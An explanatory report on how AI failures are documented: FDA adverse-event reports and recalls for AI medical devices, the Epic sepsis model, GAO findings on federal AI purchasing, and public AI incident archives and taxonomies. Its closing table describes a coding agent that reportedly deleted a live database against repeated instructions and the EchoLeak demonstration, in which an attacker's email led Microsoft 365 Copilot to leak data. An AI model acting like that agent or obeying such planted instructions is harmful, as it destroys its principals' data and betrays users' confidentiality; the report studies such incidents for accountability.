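Reports go into a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who must file them:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
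| Hospital | Deaths that a device may have caused | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries that a device may have caused | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The hospital rules also cover nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. Anyone else can report voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's safety-reporting programme. Clinicians use Form 3500 and patients use Form 3500B, according to a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

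Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Suppose an AI tool that moves urgent brain scans up the queue fails to flag a bleed, but a radiologist happens to open the scan in time. If someone phones the manufacturer about this near miss, the call counts as a complaint, and the company must assess whether it has to report the event. The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge whether its own product malfunctioned.

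The FDA warns in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that adverse-event reports alone cannot show how often a problem occurs or what caused it. People under-report events, nobody has verified that the device was at fault, and the reports don't show how much the device was used.

### The 943 reports on AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023 with reports in MAUDE. Their dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports.

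Two products account for 594 of the reports (63 per cent): bioMérieux's laboratory system for identifying microbes (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which patients use with a phone app (275). The article also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of reports, but the four most-reported product types in its own table make up only 82 per cent. On either figure, MAUDE contains very little information about most medical AI.

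The two companies may be more careful about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out. People may also use their products more, or spot errors in them more easily, since a patient who feels fine will question an alarming glucose reading. A small number of reports can be just as misleading. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had only two, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

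Of the 943 events, MAUDE classifies 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and neither family's account linked the death to the device. One injury report concerned a patient whose HeartFlow heart analysis had come back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a new scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst rather than the software.

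Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for the HeartFlow case. That is debatable, because the FDA's rules recognise that user error can contribute to a reportable event, and the patient got a wrong result whoever made the mistake. But the label describes what happened to the patient, so a researcher who counts injuries without reading the narratives learns little about the AI.

Many reports also lack basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32 per cent of the AI reports and the reporter's occupation from 30 per cent, compared with 22 and 13 per cent for devices in general. None of the AI reports gave the location, but the problem is not specific to AI, since 90 per cent of all device reports omit it too. Some manufacturers tried to fill the gaps and failed. DarioHealth, for example, noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

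### What the form cannot record

Many AI errors can be seen only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 80 per cent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. A report on any one of those patients would not reveal the problem.

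Changes in the patients raise the same difficulty. A tool developed on younger, obese men may do worse on older, thinner men, even if diabetes is equally common in both groups. Statisticians call this change in the mix of inputs "covariate shift". In "concept drift", the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes, so a pattern that used to predict illness no longer does. Either can lower a tool's accuracy even when the software runs as its makers intended. Some taxonomies for AI incidents cover such causes, but a drop in accuracy across a population is not an "adverse event" under FDA's rules.

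A third gap concerns similar patients who get different answers. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer tool that responds to the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so flags harmless moles more often on pale patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has nothing to compare the result with.

One proposal is for manufacturers to report every quarter on significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. This would put the burden on the companies that can change the software. But a manufacturer may not know that a hospital has opened a clinic for older patients, and the proposal's proponents accept that manufacturers will miss some changes.

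### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because it shows that the manufacturer or the FDA decided the problem needed action. As with Waymo's cars, a recalled product may be corrected rather than removed.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked all 950 AI devices on FDA's list against its recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 devices, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled. These devices accounted for 182 recall events, with each pairing of a recall number and a device counted as one event. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 events.

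Of the 182 events, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices use this route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not require a new trial on patients.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies probably sell more units, so more people have the chance to find a fault. The study did not adjust for how much hospitals used each device.

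A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. Companies or FDA had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The raw recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for those with one.

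Much of that difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for other features of the device and shrank uncertain estimates. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the estimated one-year chance of recall was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, with heavily overlapping ranges. Whether a product included hardware mattered more. Part of the link that Lee and colleagues found may therefore be due to differences between types of product, although testing before release could still prevent some recalls.

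Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching record in either source. The search was by product name and may have missed some records, but someone relying on these two sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

### The Epic sepsis model

Some widely used medical AI falls outside this channel. Epic built a model into its electronic health-record software to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals received the model as part of that software, without FDA clearance. US law exempts some decision-support tools from device rules if clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the FDA relaxing its oversight of such tools.

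Evidence of the model's failures came from researchers who tested it on hospital records. They determined which patients had had sepsis, then compared this with the model's scores. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

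University of Michigan researchers published the best-known test in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different threshold would have meant fewer missed cases but more false alarms, or the reverse. It could not have raised the AUC, which takes every threshold into account, but refitting the model to the hospital's own patients might have.

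Epic later made that change. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while version 2, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data. Version 2 also uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on most earlier results. However, performance varied a lot between institutions, and the study still reported a low share of correct alerts and a high number of alerts.

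A model can have a good AUC and still raise many false alarms, because most patients do not have sepsis. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. It gives 40 correct alerts and about 142 false ones. Nurses who find that nearly four alerts in five are wrong may start to ignore them all.

A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers evaluate it. Many use the highest score the model gave during a patient's whole stay. If that score came two hours after a doctor started antibiotics, the model gets credit for a warning that came too late to help. Checking every prediction at the time the model made it takes more work, but is much closer to what a nurse needs to know.

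### Errors that clinicians do not see

When an AI tool misses a sepsis case, it produces no alert, so the nurse has nothing to question. If the patient gets worse, staff will probably blame the infection or their own delay. A false alarm is easier to spot but may seem too ordinary to report. Babic and colleagues describe doctors who ignore an unhelpful tool without reporting it. The manufacturer may never hear about this because people do not usually consider an unhelpful tool faulty.

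Clinicians sometimes discover an AI system's error only later or at a different hospital. A radiologist who agrees with software that a scan is clear may never learn that another hospital found a tumour a year later.

Hospitals can look for such errors through routine local monitoring, without waiting for a complaint. The quickest checks don't require patients' diagnoses. If a hospital installs a new scanner and the share of scans that an AI tool marks as urgent falls from 8 per cent to 5 per cent in a week, someone should find out why. The patients may have changed, or the tool may be less accurate on the new images.

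To measure accuracy, the hospital also has to find out which patients were ill. Staff can re-read a random sample of the scans that the tool did not flag, and check patients' later tests and admissions. They should look at results separately by age, sex and ethnic group, since the tool can perform well on average but poorly for one group.

A hospital that sees few cases may take months to notice that a tool has got worse. Suppose a tool normally misses 10 per cent of brain bleeds, and a hospital sees 20 bleeds a month. If the miss rate doubles, the hospital should expect four misses a month instead of two. But even if the tool had not changed, it would miss four or more by chance in about one month in eight. Over six months, the hospital should expect 24 misses instead of 12, a difference that is much easier to detect. Six similar hospitals that pooled their results could find the problem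 in one month, provided it affected all of them.

Wrong sepsis alerts are even harder to identify, because the definition of sepsis affects which patients count as cases. Also, if a nurse responds to a useful alert and early treatment stops the illness from developing, the record may show a false alarm. A hospital therefore needs to check what staff did after an alert as well as the final diagnosis.

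Validating a model locally takes analysts, clinicians' time and access to the tool's stored scores, which a small hospital may not have. The study of version 2 recommends that every institution do it, but notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without local validation.

### FDA's steps since 2025

In January 2025 FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes a passage from the draft warning that a device's performance may degrade in use and saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor it. Such guidance is not binding. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and *CDRH New* (2026), the device centre's news page, lists no final version between August and 25 November 2026.

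In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December, FDA then asked what hospitals and companies measure to track performance in practice, where the data come from, and what drop in performance should lead to action. FDA acknowledged that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

Device makers replied that FDA could use its existing controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those controls include complaint handling, which works when someone notices a problem, such as a strange reading from a glucose meter, but does much less when software misses a tumour and nobody knows.

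In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is meant to replace MAUDE and six other databases and to publish reports in real time. The FDA planned to move device reports to the new system by the end of May, though The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), users should get device reports going back to 1986 and tools for charting them. This should help researchers find patterns sooner, but the launch did not change what companies have to report. Hospitals still do not have to report a bleed that an AI system missed but a radiologist caught.

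FDA is also considering whether monitoring a device after release could justify accepting less certainty about it beforehand. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices raises this possibility, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and stresses that it is not guidance. The argument for accepting less certainty is that no test before release can cover everything a generative model might write. The risk is that patients will use a device about which less is known, while the planned monitoring isn't carried out.

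In September the FDA also published a notice on exempting some radiology AI from 510(k) review, including software that detects disease or sorts urgent scans. If these products skip that review, a hospital's own checks may be the first independent test of whether they work on its patients.

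## Government agencies that buy AI

A hospital can compare an AI tool's scores with its patients' later diagnoses only if it can get those scores, and its access may depend on its contract. US federal agencies have the same problem with the AI they buy, and they are buying more of it. Their use of AI reportedly more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. An agency that knows which contract terms to ask for could save the next one a lot of trouble, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four large agencies had no routine way to pass on what they learned.

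### Thirteen purchases

GAO examined 13 purchases in depth: four at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), four at the Department of Defense, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. The purchases included face matching at airports, seizure detection for veterans and targeting software for Army combat vehicles. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and asked officials whether and how they had written down what they learned.

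The auditors chose the 13 for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is across the government. The main finding, which depends less on the sample, is that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI. Officials at all four said this was because their departments' policies did not require it. GAO read the policies and confirmed that none required anyone to record lessons, though some described learning lessons as valuable.

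Officials could have written a memo without being required to, but an official with a system to deliver gains little from spending an afternoon on notes for another department. A requirement would at least justify the time.

The VA bought an AI system called SoKAT to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the system in January 2023, before it entered full use, because SoKAT did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Officials did not document any lessons, although the VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. A short note on how they had compared SoKAT with the existing tools could have helped the teams responsible for those purchases decide whether their own systems were worth the money.

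GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policy so that officials must collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a shared repository run by GSA. All four agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO's online tracker listed all four recommendations as open in late April, only two weeks after the report came out.

### What FEMA staff noticed

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, used an AI model to find damaged buildings in aerial images after natural disasters. Staff noticed that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions that differed from those in its training images. According to GAO, staff gave the vendor feedback to improve the model but did not document that feedback. FEMA later chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months.

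Telling the vendor was sensible, because the vendor could retrain the model. But other FEMA staff could use the same contract for a disaster elsewhere in the country, and they had no record to consult. The published account gives only part of what they would have needed:

| Part of the record | What GAO's account gives | What a useful record would add |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | The model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart | Which types it confused, and how often |
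| The conditions | Aerial images taken after natural disasters | The place, the type of disaster and the quality of the images |
| The software | Machine learning and computer vision | The version, and the regions in its training images |
| The evidence | Staff noticed the problem | How many buildings they checked, and against what |
| The effect | Not given | Whether anyone relied on a wrong result |
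| The remedy | Staff gave the vendor input | What the vendor changed, and whether FEMA tested it again |

The first row matters because an average error rate from one place can be badly wrong for another. In an invented example, the model misjudges the damage to 5 per cent of houses and 30 per cent of mobile homes. It makes 125 errors in a county with 700 houses and 300 mobile homes, but 250 in a county with 200 houses and 800 mobile homes. Staff in the second county who knew only the first county's average would expect half as many errors as they got.

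Keeping the vendor may have been reasonable, since a model that confuses mobile homes with houses may still find flattened streets much faster than inspectors can. But a written record of the fault would have helped the decision-maker weigh it, or ask for a new test before deciding.

DHS officials told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the system. A record would now most help the people who buy the next damage-assessment tool, and the staff who noticed the problem may have left by then.

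### The shared repository

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets out how most federal agencies should buy AI. It gave the General Services Administration (GSA) until 20 October 2025 to develop an online repository, open only to executive branch agencies, where they could share what they knew about buying AI. The memorandum suggests including standard contract clauses, negotiated prices, and ways to write terms on documentation and testing.

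Price information alone could make the site worthwhile. The Army received a proposal for AI targeting software at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees. It rejected the proposal, and another buyer with a similar quote would probably find that useful to know. Officials at all the agencies GAO studied said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. They wanted lessons from other buyers and contract terms that an agency had already vetted.

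But there was little reason to expect many contributions. The memorandum uses "should" for contributing and "must" for many of its other instructions. The four agencies, including GSA, which was responsible for building the repository, were not systematically collecting anything they could contribute.

The suggested contents also don't include reports of failures in use. The list only gives examples, so FEMA could have submitted a note about dwelling types, but a colleague looking for a warning about an image model might not think to search a library of contract clauses. State emergency managers, who work with FEMA after disasters, could not open the site.

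Agencies have good reason to concentrate on contracts rather than on notes about particular models, which go out of date quickly. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista. A contract clause that lets the agency test each new version remains useful whichever company ends up leading the market.

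### How contract terms control access to failure data

Officials can use lessons about buying AI to write better contracts, with terms on who owns the data, who may test the software and what the vendor must disclose. From a record of a failure in use, the next user can learn what the software got wrong and under what conditions. The contract often determines whether the organisation using the software can get the evidence for such a record.

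FEMA did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract for the damage-assessment model, so it could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies or the states. Some of those partners would have had people in the damaged areas who could see which buildings the model had assessed incorrectly.

FEMA had a different problem with a generative AI tool that helped write plans for protecting communities from natural hazards. To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. Staff told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the tool. FEMA could still read the drafts for mistakes itself.

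A failure is also hard to record when nobody has defined what the software should do. GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. If the chatbot gives a technician the wrong instructions, GSA may have no written requirement to measure it against.

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum addresses several of these problems in contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and in older contracts that agencies renew after that date. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. Vendors must provide the access and time for independent tests. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real use and be hidden from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune the software to the test.

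With these rights, FEMA could have run the same labelled images of houses, flats and mobile homes through every new version of the model. GSA does something similar on USAi, its platform of chat models for federal staff. It runs a set of tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

Contracts also must not prohibit agencies from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests its system or what the tests found. The memorandum does not define "internally", which could mean within one agency or across the government. A cautious lawyer could choose the narrower reading and keep a bad test result out of the repository.

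Agencies also need people who can use these rights. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, told GAO that they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. An agency without such staff could obtain a vendor's logs and still not understand why the model had failed.

### GSA's clause for language models

In 2026 GSA also wrote a standard clause for contracts involving large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The broader March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of the system's outputs, including logs and metadata. It required vendors to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, and to provide a way for agencies to report "operational concerns" without classifying them as incidents. Such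 a channel would have suited FEMA's staff, who had noticed a weakness in a model and did not need to show that it had harmed anyone.

Companies objected that the draft was too broad. In June GSA changed the clause's title to refer to data "within" language models, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) suggested that this might be little more than rebranding, since many terms still controlled the system itself. GSA issued the final version on 28 September. It excludes logs and metadata from the outputs the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

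Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping their logs, which can reveal how a product works. An agency can investigate a failure without owning the logs, as long as it can read the relevant parts. The final clause provides some of this access. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, when a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents, the agency must be able to see a summary of the steps the system records. An investigator could then check which document a chatbot used before giving a wrong answer, if the system recorded that step.

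The duty to report incidents is less helpful. It applies when an incident may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. These information security terms fit a leak or a break-in, but a chatbot that misstates a benefits rule would probably not trigger a report, even if hundreds of people followed its advice.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that a vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model's outputs less truthful or its performance worse. The government may also run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time. These rights could produce good evidence of failures, but the agency has to do the testing. The notice requirement also does not cover faults that the model has had from the start.

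The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It could cover a tool like FEMA's planning assistant, which used generative AI and which FEMA bought through a GSA purchasing schedule. It would not cover FEMA's damage-assessment model, because that model analysed images and was not a language model.

### Why the Defense Department was on the list

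As of September 2025, Defense Department policy did not require officials who bought AI to record what they learned, even though the military services have run lessons-learned programmes for decades. The Army, for example, sends observers with written questions to exercises.

The most likely explanation is that one part of the department learns from exercises and another buys the software. GAO addressed its recommendation to the office of the under secretary for acquisition, which oversees buying. An observer at an exercise may report that an AI tool left out a message about a broken bridge, but the official who renews the licence may never see the report. When an official forgets to ask for access to the logs, colleagues have no post-exercise review in which to discuss the mistake. In 2015, even lessons about contractors that had reached the military's shared database were hard to find.

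Some programmes did learn from earlier problems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme uses computer vision to find possible targets in images for people to assess. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since written more specific terms on data rights and are adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test the vendors' products before committing to larger ones.

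By NATO's standard, some of these are lessons learned, because the programme changed how it buys. But another programme could still start with the same vague contract. A department strategy from June 2022 called for a toolkit with standard wording for testing, monitoring and data rights, which could have spread such lessons. In September 2025, the toolkit was reportedly still under development.

Secrecy limits what the department can share. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum does not apply to intelligence agencies, including the one that runs Maven, or to AI that is part of a national security system. But sharing a contract clause that lets the buyer test every new version would reveal much less than sharing a record of a targeting model's failures, and GAO described several of Maven's lessons about buying AI in a public report.

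## Public archives of AI incidents

The public archives of AI failures are open to state emergency managers, who cannot open GSA's repository, and to hospitals, which cannot search most of the Army's lessons. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in November 2020 to make similar failures less likely. Its editors work mainly from press reports and, unlike NHTSA, cannot demand a company's records, so the cause of a failure is often missing from its entry.

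### From a news story to a record

In Incident 2 of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reprints the record with two of the news stories it is based on.

A record starts when somebody submits a story. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 123 named people had sent 4,932, and anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Most contributors pass on incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

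An editor then decides whether the story belongs in the archive. It has to allege harm or near harm, and an AI system has to be involved. The New Jersey case clearly involved harm, but it is less clear that it involved AI. One of the stories mentions only "an automated machine", and a machine can puncture a can without AI. The editors accepted the case, but a researcher counting AI failures might want to leave it out.

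The editor also has to check whether the event is already in the archive. In one headline about the warehouse, 54 workers were treated and one was in critical condition, while in the other, 24 were sent to hospital. Both stories are about the same can, so the editors linked them to one incident instead of recording two. Their summary mentions only the 24 in hospital, so a researcher who adds up injuries from the summaries will get a lower total than one who reads the stories.

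Editors do this matching by hand. Russo and colleagues tested software to help them, using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The best type of model converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranks the existing incidents by how close they are to the new story. Using the full text as well as the headline improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. An editor would still have to decide whether the top match is the same event, because the program ranks existing incidents even when the story is about a new one.

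### Hard cases

Many AI incidents have unclear boundaries. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the ones they found difficult over seven years of cataloguing incidents.

Some incidents have no clear start or end. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm had no obvious end, since many of the children went into foster care. The archive has one entry for the whole scandal, although each family could reasonably count as a separate incident.

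Some failures repeat many times, as when a translation program makes the same sexist error for thousands of people. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) proposed calling such repeats "variants", meaning events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already on file. Editors can use the label only if they know the causes, which press reports often leave out. One entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, because the reporting gave no way to separate them.

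How journalists cover events also affects the count. A deepfake video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry because reporters covered it as a single event. A Russian disinformation campaign in Latin America also has one entry, though it included many pieces of content.

Sometimes the editors cannot identify anyone who was harmed. For example, YouTube's software reportedly recommended videos alleging election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer. The editors included the case as a possible harm to society, but they consider such cases perhaps the hardest to compare with others.

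Some facts may also be permanently unavailable. Amazon may know what its robot's sensors detected even if the public does not, but if someone has erased the logs, a reporting law cannot recover them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, so whether it caused the incident often remains a matter of judgement.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

Two other large archives draw on public reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human curators and also covers algorithms that are not AI.

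| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Submitted news articles, and some legal filings, academic papers and social media posts | Groups of news articles from a media-tracking platform | Public sources, mainly news |
| What it includes | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents with actual harm, and hazards under a separate label | Public events and controversies that caused or could cause harm |
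| Who sorts the reports | Human editors | Language models | Human curators |
| Size | 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 | More than 2,000 incidents |

The AIAAIC figure comes from Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, and is approximate.

Automation helps explain why the OECD's archive is so much larger than the AIID. In 2025 the OECD's archive was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The AIID added 109 incidents in the three months to April 2026, or about 36 a month.

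However, a larger archive may not contain more separate events. The OECD's software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story published a month after an accident, perhaps when someone sues, as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot self-harm cases returned 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD archive, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories that combined many cases. Of the AIID's 12 matches for the same year, six were individual cases.

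The OECD's archive is more useful for spotting a type of failure that has just reached the news, because nobody has to submit the story first. The AIID's hand-checked entries are the better starting point for counting events.

### One accident in four taxonomies

Each of the four main taxonomies classifies a different aspect of an incident. The one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers harm, and Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers technical causes. The two from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cover how a risk arises and what kind of risk it is. The entries below illustrate how the warehouse accident could be coded and are not the archive's own labels.

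| Taxonomy | Question | The bear-spray accident |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred? | Tangible harm to people's health |
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work, and what went wrong technically? | Goal: handling warehouse goods. Method: unknown. Failure: potentially, poor detection of objects |
| MIT causal | Did a person or an AI system cause it, on purpose or not, and before or after release? | AI system, unintentional, after release |
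| MIT domain | Which of seven areas of risk does it belong to? | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The CSET taxonomy defines "tangible" harm as observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as damage to a person's rights, is harder to code because people from different cultures may disagree about whether it occurred. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate differences between coders.

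GMF records uncertainty more openly. A coder marks each label "known" or "potential" and saves the passage from the report and the reasoning behind the label, so a later editor with better evidence can upgrade or remove the label. In the warehouse case, "poor detection of objects" should stay "potential" unless Amazon or an investigator publishes more. Someone may have put the can in the wrong place, in which case "AI system" may also be the wrong cause in MIT's taxonomy.

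The GMF taxonomy fits some incidents badly. When a criminal makes a convincing deepfake of a doctor, the software works as its makers intended, so there is no technical failure to classify.

Coding incidents also takes a lot of work. In 2024, the AIID held a little over 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that nobody had applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. A search by cause or harm can therefore miss relevant incidents that no one has coded.

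### Language models as coders

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID incidents under five schemes: MIT's causal taxonomy, its seven domains, their 24 subdomains, a severity rating for each of ten types of harm, and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test that compared eight models with human experts.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents from the original reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of answers. The researchers compared each model's answers with this set. The target was the level of agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion.

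The human raters often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. MIT used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of three steps counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one step. With agreement this low, a chart showing a rise in "severe" incidents is weak evidence of a real rise, whoever did the coding.

With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the human level on severity, cause and domain. On subdomains, some models fell short by about one incident in ten. The models were much weaker on the EU's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. Across all the models and instructions tested, 57 per cent of the wrong ratings on this scale were too low and 43 per cent too high, so the errors did not lean strongly either way.

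The researchers then asked one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to read the explanations for the wrong answers and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

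This is encouraging, but the test was small and somewhat generous. It used ten incidents, so on the schemes with one label per incident, a single changed answer moves the match rate by ten percentage points. The researchers also used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to score them, though MIT plans to check future versions on separate incidents. The human target may also be too low. The models only had to do as well as a reviewer did at matching his colleague's first attempt, and a reviewer would probably match an agreed answer he had helped write more often than that.

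### The Agent Incident Registry

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending emails. To learn from an agent's failure, an engineer needs to know what the agent could do and what triggered the failure, which general archives don't consistently record. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built an archive of such events, described in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates, and ended up with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026.

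The registry has fields for whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or gave a person advice that the person followed. Others cover how the event became public, how independently the agent was working, which part of the system was involved, what triggered the failure and what safeguards were in place. Each record also separates real harm from a demonstration that harm was possible. Two records from 2025 show why this matters:

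| Field | Replit | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions | Researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data |
| Trigger | No attacker; the agent was doing a coding task | Instructions in an email from an attacker |
| Independence | Semi-autonomous: it ran several commands without approval for each | Assistant: it fetched the email while answering a user |
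| Outcome | Real harm | Demonstrated only; nobody documented harm to a customer |

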